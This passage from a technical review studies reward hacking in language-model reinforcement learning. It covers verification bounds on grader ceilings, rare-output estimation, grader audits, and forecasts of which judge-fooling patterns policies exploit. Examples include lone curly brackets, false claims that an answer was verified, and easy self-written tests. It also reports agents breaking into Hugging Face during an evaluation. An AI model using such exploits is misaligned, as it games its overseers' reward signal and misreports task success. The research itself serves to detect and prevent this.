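Linear bounds do not always succeed. If the second term is changed to $\text{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, the true maximum is still 1, but the two lines add up to $x_1 + 0.5$, which can be as large as 1.5. Branch-and-bound closes the gap by splitting the problem wherever a relu's sign is uncertain:

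| Case | Upper bound on the score |
|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2 < 1$ | 1 |
| $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$ and $x_1 \ge x_2$ | 1 |
| $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$ and $x_1 < x_2$ | 1 |

At each step, the verifier discards any case whose upper bound is no higher than a score it has already found, and splits the others again. If it runs out of time, the largest remaining bound is still a certified upper bound on the maximum, and the best score found is a lower bound. The designer can then see how far apart the two bounds are, which isn't possible with a search alone.

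Each split can double the amount of computation, so a network with 300 relus can have $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$. Vorobyov and Ilyushin cite a proof that verifying such networks is NP-complete. The proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a list of logical clauses. A general verification method that is always fast would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible. Models built on Llama use a smooth curve, SiLU, instead of relu. SiLU is still curved when the sign of its input is known, so each split helps less.

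### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Developers of verifiers compare their tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the required property in 1,982 of these and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. Even SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that never splits a problem, settled 46%.

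These figures depend on the size of the region each problem covers. The table lists some of the networks and the number of inputs that can vary for each.

| Network's task | Parameters | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences from their embeddings | 4,000 | 30 |
| Advising aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 5 |
| Classifying images with a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
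| Generating a road image and estimating a distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| Classifying images with VGG16 | 138 million | up to about 150,000 |

It may be feasible to compute a bound for a network with tens of millions of parameters if only five inputs vary. When thousands of inputs vary, the problem usually allows each to change only slightly. The transformer problems let each pixel change by at most 1/255 of its range, and some of the VGG16 problems let only a single pixel change. A bound covering every possible reply would have to let every token change completely. For a 2,048-token reply scored by a reward model of width 4,096, that means 8.4 million varying inputs.

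Verifiers can fail even when the changes to a network's input are small. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems on image classifiers trained to be robust to such changes. It failed to settle 5% of the problems overall and 14% of those for the hardest network.

Transformers are even harder to verify. The two in the competition have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and their designers replaced layer normalisation with a simpler kind to make verification easier. An 8-billion-parameter reward model is about 100,000 times larger. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) attributes the extra difficulty to softmax and to the way attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Linear bounds on each quantity do not give a linear bound on their product.

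Memory is another limit, because standard verifiers keep the weights and the matrices for the linear bounds on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the weights between two GPUs, which reduced peak memory on wide networks by 34% to 39% with no loss of accuracy. Splitting the weights does not reduce the number of cases.

The software can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and fourth-placed NeuralSAT had 94. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that another program can check. Until then, a certified ceiling also depends on the verifier having no relevant bugs.

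### Certificates for text cover small changes

Researchers have certified some text classifiers, but mostly against limited edits. The sentence classifiers in the competition detect either medical queries or users asking whether they are talking to a robot. The benchmark's designers paraphrased each sentence, converted the versions into vectors of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box around them. The verifier checks whether every point in the box gets the right label.

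The proof covers only the small classifier, not the separate language model that produces the vectors. The box may contain points that no sentence produces, and a new paraphrase may produce a vector outside it.

Other certificates cover word substitutions. *S-GBT* (2026) cites earlier work that propagates intervals through text classifiers, and proposes training models so that their gradients vary less when the input changes. It reports significantly better certified robustness on several datasets.

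*CluCERT* (2025) hides most of the words at random, classifies what remains and averages the results over many attempts. If an attacker changes $d$ of a text's $n$ words and each attempt keeps $s$ words, the probability that an attempt includes at least one changed word is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s}\bigg/\binom{n}{s}$$

In all other attempts, the classifier receives the same words as before, so the average can change by at most $\Delta$. The same bound holds for any grader with scores from 0 to 1. If a reply has 100 words and ten are kept, changing one word can raise the average score by at most 0.10, changing five by at most 0.42, and changing 20 by at most 0.90.

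A failing reply that scores 0.2 therefore cannot score above 0.62 after five substitutions. The bound limits the gain from small edits, but a policy can rewrite the entire reply, which makes $\Delta$ equal to 1 and the bound useless. The bound also applies only to the averaged grader, which may be inaccurate because it uses only a tenth of each reply.

One certificate for reward models covers a different kind of change. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage Sign Robustness* (2026) asks how much the weights of the scoring layer could change before a reply moved from above its group's average score to below it, or the reverse. This matters because training makes above-average replies more likely. For a scoring layer that takes a weighted sum, the smallest such change has length

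$$\frac{\big|w\cdot(h_j-\bar h)\big|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|}$$

where $h_j$ is the vector that enters the scoring layer for reply $j$ and $\bar h$ is the group's average. A small value warns that a slight error in the reward model could reverse the training signal. But the certificate concerns replies that the policy has already written, so it gives no maximum for others.

### The failing set has to be a formula

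The maximum reward over all replies is a valid upper bound on the ceiling, because those replies include the failing ones. But even if a perfect verifier computes this maximum, it may be much too high, because the highest-scoring reply might perform the task. To calculate the ceiling itself, the verifier needs a formal constraint that excludes every reply that performs the task.

In the first two-input example, suppose an input counts as failing only if both numbers are at most 0.3. This constraint reduces the interval bound from 2 to 0.6 and the exact maximum from 1 to 0.3.

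Some failing replies are equally easy to specify. An empty reply or a fixed refusal is a single string, so the designer can score it for a given prompt. A pattern can describe replies that contain only punctuation, or replies to an arithmetic problem that never include the digits of the correct answer. The second pattern also matches correct answers written in words.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that proofs over all inputs are tractable only when such a pattern or a logical constraint defines the inputs. If the only restriction is length, a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every string. Being able to write the pattern is therefore necessary, but even then an 8-billion-parameter model is too large to verify.

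No comparable formula defines an unhelpful reply. A designer could define one with a second network, and maximise the reward model's score over all replies that the second network rates below some threshold. The specification language used in the competition gained support for several networks in 2026, so a designer can now at least express such a problem. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) suggests defining buggy code similarly, as code for which GPT-4 answers "YES" when asked whether it contains any bugs.

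This solves only the formal problem. The verifier now has to analyse both networks, and the second network will score some replies incorrectly. If it scores an exploit too highly, as the reward model does, the constraint excludes that exploit and the certified ceiling is too low. If it scores a good answer too low, that answer may set the ceiling.

### Estimating rare outputs from activations

Wu and Hilton estimate the probability that a random input produces a particular output, even when that output is too rare to appear in a sample. Their estimate uses the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute for a given input, and is easier to obtain than a proof.

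The experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers, a width of 512 and a vocabulary of about 48,000 tokens. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings or random Spanish words, with every token drawn independently. For each model and distribution, the targets were 256 tokens that the model ranked first with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The true probabilities were measured on 4.3 billion inputs, but each estimation method was allowed only 65,536 model calls. With that budget, ordinary sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

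Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a distribution $q$ that makes the rare output more common, then correct for the change:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right]$$

Here $p$ is the original distribution, $M(x)$ is the model's output and $t$ is the rare token. One method uses gradients to adjust the probability of each input token separately. The other changes one token at a time, much like the token-swapping searches for high reward, so it can exploit combinations of tokens. Both have to find inputs that produce the rare output, so when they succeed, the designer gets examples of those inputs as well as an estimate.

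Quadratic logit decomposition records the vector of activations just before the output layer for $n$ inputs and splits each vector into two uncorrelated parts, $a$ and $b$. It then combines every $a$ with every $b$ to make $n^2$ artificial vectors and counts how many would produce the rare output. The method does not need an example of an input that produces this output.

Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are single numbers, each following a standard bell curve, and that the rare output occurs when their sum exceeds 6. The probability is about 1 in 90,000, so 1,000 real samples would probably contain no example, while the million combinations would contain about 11.

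Importance sampling gave the best results, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, was barely better than a constant guess. Among the importance-sampling methods, the one that adjusted tokens separately worked better on smaller models, while the one that could use combinations of tokens worked better on larger models.

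Wu and Hilton remain interested in activations because searching for inputs can fail completely. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

### Why the estimate is not a proof

Quadratic logit decomposition assumes that $a$ and $b$ are independent, when they are only uncorrelated. If a large $a$ always comes with a small $b$, the method counts combinations that no input can produce. If both parts become extreme on the same few inputs, as might happen with an exploit, the method can miss most of the risk.

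Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the method mostly overestimated rare probabilities. Their alternative breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones:

$$\Pr(s \ge \tau) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1})$$

where $s$ measures how close the activations are to producing the rare output, and the levels $L_k$ rise from minus infinity to the target $\tau$. At each level, the algorithm discards the activations that fall short, copies the others and moves the copies slightly. Nine steps with a probability of one in ten are enough to reach one in a billion.

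When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, this method beat the strongest earlier one on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. Quadratic logit decomposition could do better when underestimates are penalised much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. A designer concerned about a dangerous exploit may prefer a method that errs in that direction.

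The new method still depends on a distribution fitted to the activations. Its estimate would be unbiased for that distribution, but the distribution may include activations that no text produces or underweight some that real text produces.

Neither study estimated reward-model scores, but the output could be defined as a score above some threshold. Replies that the starting model gives once in a billion responses correspond to a KL budget of 20.7 nats, while 65,536 ordinary samples reach only 11.1 nats. These methods could nearly double the range over which a designer can estimate the restricted ceiling if they work on larger models and on natural text, whose tokens are not independent. The designer would also have to identify which high-scoring replies fail the task.

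*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies a simpler problem, estimating the average output of basic networks with random weights. It lists trained networks as a key challenge and suggests that estimating their outputs will probably require the training trajectory as well as the final weights.

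## Whether training finds the exploits that set the ceiling

An exploit is available if an allowed policy could produce it and the grader would score it highly. Training discovers the exploit only if the policy produces it, is rewarded for it and then produces it more often. The ceiling, like Wahi's measure of capacity, depends only on which exploits are available. The ceiling leads to harm only when training discovers an exploit that scores near it.

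A training run of 300 steps with 256 responses per step produces 76,800 responses. If the starting policy produces a particular exploit once in a million responses, and that rate stays the same, the run has a 7% chance of producing it at least once. At a rate of one in 10,000, the run would produce it about eight times, which may still be too few to change the policy much.

### Auditing the grader before training

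Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task whose true reward a program can compute exactly. A set of security rules allows or blocks a request from a software agent, such as sending an email that contains personal data, and the model has to explain the decision. Each request has ten features, including the user's role and the destination, which can combine in 124,416 ways. The program runs the rules on every combination, so it can list every minimal set of features that settles a decision regardless of the other features.

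The true reward combines two numbers, apart from small penalties for excessive length or stating the wrong decision. Precision $P$ is the share of the cited features that belong to any of these smallest sets. Recall $R$ is the share of one such set that the explanation covers, using whichever set gives the highest share. The reward is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Arunkumar and colleagues then trained models against flawed versions of this grader. The sufficiency grader checks whether the cited features settle the decision, but doesn't penalise irrelevant ones. One explanation from late in training cites eight features, of which only three matter. Its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, so its true reward is 0.55, but the sufficiency grader gave it 1.00. The outcome-only grader checks only whether the explanation states the right decision.

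An explanation that cites all ten features always gets 1, the maximum score, from the sufficiency grader. If padded explanations count as failing, the ceiling is therefore 1. A faithful explanation also scores 1, so the exploit margin is zero. The outcome-only grader has the same ceiling and margin, because it gives full marks to a correct decision even when the reasons are irrelevant. Training against the two graders went differently even though these numbers are the same.

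To compare graders before training, Arunkumar and colleagues wrote test explanations, some faithful, some padded and some with no reasons. They measured each grader's selection error, which is the probability that it gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error. They also recorded whether each grader was optimistic, meaning its average score was above the true average, or pessimistic, meaning it was below.

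The selection error was 0.208 for the sufficiency grader and 0.504, no better than chance, for the outcome-only grader. A second audit used the rule sets from training and gave slightly different values. The table shows these values and the results of training a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps. Where two values appear, they come from runs with different random seeds.

| Grader | Selection error | Average gap | Steps that taught nothing | True reward after training |
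|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 137 | 0.714 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0, 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 26 | 0.865 |
| Exact, but with one rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |

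In the first sufficiency run, true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667 while the grader scored the same explanations at 0.940, and the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5. The policy learned to pad even though padding scores no higher than a faithful explanation, so a zero margin is not enough to make a grader safe. Padding is easier because it doesn't require working out which features matter.

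The outcome-only run failed for another reason. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so all eight in a group usually scored 1. With no above-average score, there was nothing to reinforce. The policy did not change in 137 of the 150 steps, and true reward ended close to where it started.

The judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku, did no measurable harm, but its job was narrow. It listed the features that each explanation cited, and the exact program calculated the score from that list. There was also only one run, and nobody searched for text that would fool the judge. Its ceiling could be high even though 150 steps of training found nothing to exploit.

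Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a simple formula to how much true reward each flawed grader cost, compared with training on the exact one:

$$\text{loss} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

Here $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of steps that changed the policy, which a short trial run can estimate. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic graders and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives $1.81 \times 0.209 \times 0.547 = 0.207$, and the real loss was 0.204. About two thirds of that loss is improvement the policy missed, and the rest is a decline from its starting level. For the outcome-only grader, the formula gives 0.071, less than half the real loss of 0.158.

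The size of the loss in true reward did not replicate. Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote the training code for different software and hardware and ran the sufficiency grader ten more times, with two base models. True reward fell in all ten runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven. But the losses were between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs, and $\beta$ fell to 0.565 and 0.175. They tested several explanations, including numerical precision, the number of trainable parameters and the amount of training, and none accounted for the difference. The audit can therefore identify a dangerous grader, but can't yet predict how much true reward will be lost.

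Measuring selection error also requires someone to know which of two outputs is worse. Here a program made that judgment, but a designer with a chatbot's reward model would need human labels. Because selection error is an average over the test outputs, an exploit missing from those outputs has no effect on it, even if that exploit sets the ceiling.

### Including how often the policy tries each exploit

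An audit of the grader alone gives the same answer for every policy. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, also measured the policy. They used judges that compare an answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer, and 14 patterns known to fool such judges. The patterns include a lone curly bracket, the words "Thought process:" and various claims that the answer is correct. For each pattern they calculated its exposure, the number of rewarded responses it should earn per training step at the start:

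$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of responses per step, which was 256. The propensity $p$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that fit the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern.

In one run, 2.13% of the policy's responses claimed that an "advanced algorithm" had confirmed the answer, and the judge accepted this claim on 61% of problems. Another 0.59% claimed that unspecified theorems proved the answer, and the judge accepted this on 90% of problems. The exposure was 3.3 for the first claim and 1.4 for the second. The policy exploited the first claim, although a designer who tested only the judge would have expected it to exploit the second.

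The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, produced these patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Lyu and colleagues therefore used a short round of fine-tuning to introduce the patterns in different proportions, then trained each resulting policy for 300 steps. They counted a pattern as exploited when the rate of wrong answers that fitted it and fooled the judge rose by at least five percentage points and stayed there for two consecutive checks.

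The 33 main runs with planted patterns gave 462 combinations of run and pattern. Policies exploited at least one pattern in 12 of these runs, and the first pattern exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate was exploited first in only six of the 12 runs, and the one with the highest propensity in only two.

Lyu and colleagues also measured how often each score ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one. In the 24 runs with their four main judges, exposure did so 97.4% of the time, the false-positive rate 93.7%, and propensity 84.7%. Testing the judge alone therefore gives a good idea of which patterns are at risk. Measuring the policy helps most in predicting which pattern appears first.

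A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether policies would exploit it. One judge, a fine-tuned version of another, graded ordinary answers more accurately than the original (97.9% against 93.3%), but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original in only one.

The experiment is artificial because the patterns were planted, especially because they made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs. Lyu and colleagues reduced this share to between 3% and 3.8% in six further runs, each with two planted patterns, and exposure identified the first exploited pattern in all six. The predicted timing was less accurate. Exploitation began at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, so a designer relying on the forecast would have had less time than expected.

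The runs without planted patterns are the best evidence that a policy can miss a large exploit. One policy trained against a judge that accepts a lone curly bracket on 63% of problems. Only five of its 76,800 responses fitted any pattern, and it exploited nothing. Three more unplanted runs used a judge that accepts the claim about theorems on 90% of problems, so its ceiling is at least 0.90. This judge accepts only about a quarter of ordinary responses to the hard problems in those runs. The exploit would have raised reward by roughly 0.6, but none of the three policies found it.

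### Exploits spread faster on hard problems

Policies exploited the judges only on problems they could rarely solve. The reason lies in how GRPO, the training algorithm, compares the responses in a group. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share $q$ of the responses, an accepted response gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

On hard problems the judges accepted about 21% of responses, which gives each accepted response an advantage of 1.8. On easy problems they accepted about 64%, which reduces the advantage to 0.7. The judges were equally easy to fool on both sets, accepting 14.7% of the responses that fitted a pattern, but each response that fooled them changed the policy about 2.6 times as much on the hard set.

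Lyu and colleagues used this to refine their score:

$$\frac{p\,(\text{FPR}-q_0)}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

where $q_0$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that the judge accepts. The difference $\text{FPR}-q_0$ is a kind of exploit margin, measured against the policy's current average rather than against honest work. If it is negative, training makes the pattern rarer however often the policy produces it. The refined score ranked exploited patterns above unexploited ones 99.3% of the time in the main judges' runs, mostly because it gave lower scores to patterns on easy problems. A forecast therefore works better when it includes a margin as well as a propensity.

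### The same exploit arrives at different times

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict when an exploit takes over. They trained models on LeetCode programming problems. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but the prompt doesn't include the function, so a model can write an easy version and pass it. A response that compiles earns a reward of 0.5, and passing either the real tests or the model's own earns another 3. A model that writes an easy test for every problem therefore earns the maximum of 3.5 on each, the same as a model that solves them all. This ceiling is the same in every run, so it can't help predict when the exploit takes over.

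Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses hack the reward. How often a model hacks before training does not reliably predict onset, since a model with a higher initial rate sometimes took much longer to reach it. Onset also depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of responses to each one. More responses per problem tended to make onset earlier, probably because they give a rare hack more chances to appear. Starting with easy problems also tended to make it earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks. This explanation fits what Lyu and colleagues found.

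A second loophole shows why counting early hacks can mislead. In this version, passing the examples printed in the prompt earned full reward. Before training, ordinary wrong solutions that happened to pass were fairly common, and solutions that stored the example answers were much rarer, but the stored answers eventually took over.

SimHack is a small simulator that learns these effects from real training runs. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and anything else. At each simulated step, it samples responses from these probabilities and then updates them. It also updates the probabilities for other problems, because reinforcing a hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on others. Two real runs with the same settings can differ widely, so SimHack repeats the simulation many times and gives a distribution of when hacking starts.

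Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight combinations of settings. The predictions required only responses sampled from the larger model before training.

| Method | Error in median onset | Rank correlation across settings |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs with each combination of settings | 23.5% | 0.67 |

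Both methods had an error of exactly zero for one combination, which had a low learning rate. Those runs probably never reached onset, in which case the evaluation records the final step. Without that combination, SimHack is still more accurate, with an error of 12.9% against 26.9% for the other method. SimHack also takes little compute. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while five runs of the larger model take about 245 for each combination, though SimHack also has to sample the starting model.

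Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose four new problem orders, which delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard ones. A designer could use the extra time to stop training before hacking takes over, but the exploit remains available and its score does not change.

SimHack needs earlier runs on the same problems and a program that detects the hack. If the detector misses an exploit, the simulator counts it as something else and can't forecast it. The detector also labels some working solutions as hacks because they come with an easy test, so onset only approximates the point at which half of the responses fail the task.

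### An exploit that reinforcement learning did not keep

The LessWrong post *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes an attempt to make a model hack. The model had 0.5 billion parameters and played Wordle with a list of 156 words. In Wordle, a green tile marks a letter in the right place, and a yellow tile marks a letter that is in the word but in the wrong place. The most exploitable of the three scoring rules gave more points for yellow than for green, which rewards a player for finding letters without placing them correctly.

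The researcher first calculated that a program that knew the secret word could average 0.612 by exploiting the reward for yellow tiles, compared with 0.461 for realistic play aimed at solving the puzzle. For a player who doesn't know the word, the researcher estimated an advantage of only about 0.04. Adding up the points from each guess, instead of averaging them, increased that advantage to about 1.2 points per game, because a realistic tile collector would earn 3.2 to 3.4 points and a fast solver 2.0 to 2.1.

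The researcher tried seven times to produce a hacking policy with GRPO, changing the scoring rule, the way points were combined and the strength of the KL penalty. No attempt produced a policy with a higher proxy score and a lower true score than the starting model. In several attempts, the policy got better at Wordle instead.

The sixth attempt came closest to producing a hacking policy. Between about the 60th and 80th groups of games, the average game lengthened to six guesses, the maximum, and the training reward rose to 2.75. By the 100th group, the average was back to 3.75 guesses and the reward had fallen to 1.73. All games in a group used the same secret word, so some of this swing may only reflect which words came up. The seventh attempt removed the KL penalty and did not produce a hacking policy either.

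The researcher then trained the model to imitate a scripted player that collected yellow tiles without knowing the word. The model's average proxy score rose from about 0.4 to 0.52, and its share of solved games fell from more than half to 12.5%. The network could therefore carry out the exploit, even though reinforcement learning had not converged on it. The scripted player averaged 0.568, which suggests the original estimate of a 0.04 advantage was too low.

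This is weak evidence that larger models would also miss an exploit. The experiment used one small model and one random seed. 100 groups of eight games are only 800 games, about a hundredth of the responses in one of Lyu and colleagues' runs. The temporary rise in the sixth attempt also means the result could have depended on when training stopped.

### How long a forecast stays valid

This evidence can be read to mean that the ceiling overstates the risk, and that designers should forecast which exploits a policy can reach. The unplanted runs by Lyu and colleagues support this reading most directly, because a large exploit was available and policies did not use it. The Wordle attempts also support it, though less convincingly, as does Rajan's finding that leading models rarely exploited the code tests that an attacker could beat. Arunkumar and colleagues' results support it in part, because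 graders with the same ceiling had different effects on training.

SimHack shows that forecasting is possible, but it does not show that the ceiling overstates the risk. Hacking took over under most of the settings Deng and colleagues tested, and the settings mainly affected how soon it did. Policies also find exploits that nobody planted. In Zhao and colleagues' training run, for example, the policy collapsed into giving near-empty replies.

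The other reading is that a forecast applies only to the policy it was made for, while the ceiling of a fixed grader stays the same when the policy changes. Lyu and colleagues' experiment supports this too. Against the judge that accepts the claim about theorems, none of the three policies without planted patterns exploited anything, but all three matching policies with planted patterns did. The judge, problems and training length were the same, and only the fine-tuning data differed. A forecast of no exploitation would have been right for the first three policies and wrong for the others.

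A policy can also switch to a better exploit during a run. In six of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the policy began exploiting a second pattern after the first, and in each case the judge accepted the second more often. One policy began exploiting a pattern with a 61% acceptance rate at step 50, then one with a 90% rate at step 70. The second pattern's starting exposure was only 0.89, less than half that of any pattern exploited first. In these runs, longer training moved the policy closer to the ceiling, which can happen only if the policy still occasionally produces the better exploit. In a similar run, the policy had stopped producing the better exploit, and the weaker one remained dominant.

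The evidence is mixed on whether stronger policies exploit a grader more. Arunkumar and colleagues found that the sufficiency grader did almost no damage to a weak version of Phi-3.5-mini, with a loss of 0.017. When they gave the model a better start, which raised its true reward from 0.672 to 0.764, the loss rose to 0.087. But a better start did not increase the loss for their Qwen model. A policy may need some minimum ability to exploit a grader, but the damage may not grow steadily with ability after that.

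SimHack used a smaller model to predict a larger one, which suggests that designers can update a forecast with little compute. However, both models came from the same family, and the loophole was already known. None of the four studies trained a model with more than about 4 billion parameters, and Lyu and colleagues warn that larger policies may find patterns outside their list of 14. Deng and colleagues cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation as a sign that designers can't assume they will close every loophole in advance.

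A designer can at least redo the forecast for each new starting policy. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 responses per policy, about 5% of the number in one training run. If a pattern never appears in that sample, its exposure is at most 0.19 with 95% confidence, a tenth of the lowest exposure at which any policy in the main runs exploited a pattern. Early exploitation of that pattern is therefore unlikely, but only for the sampled policy.
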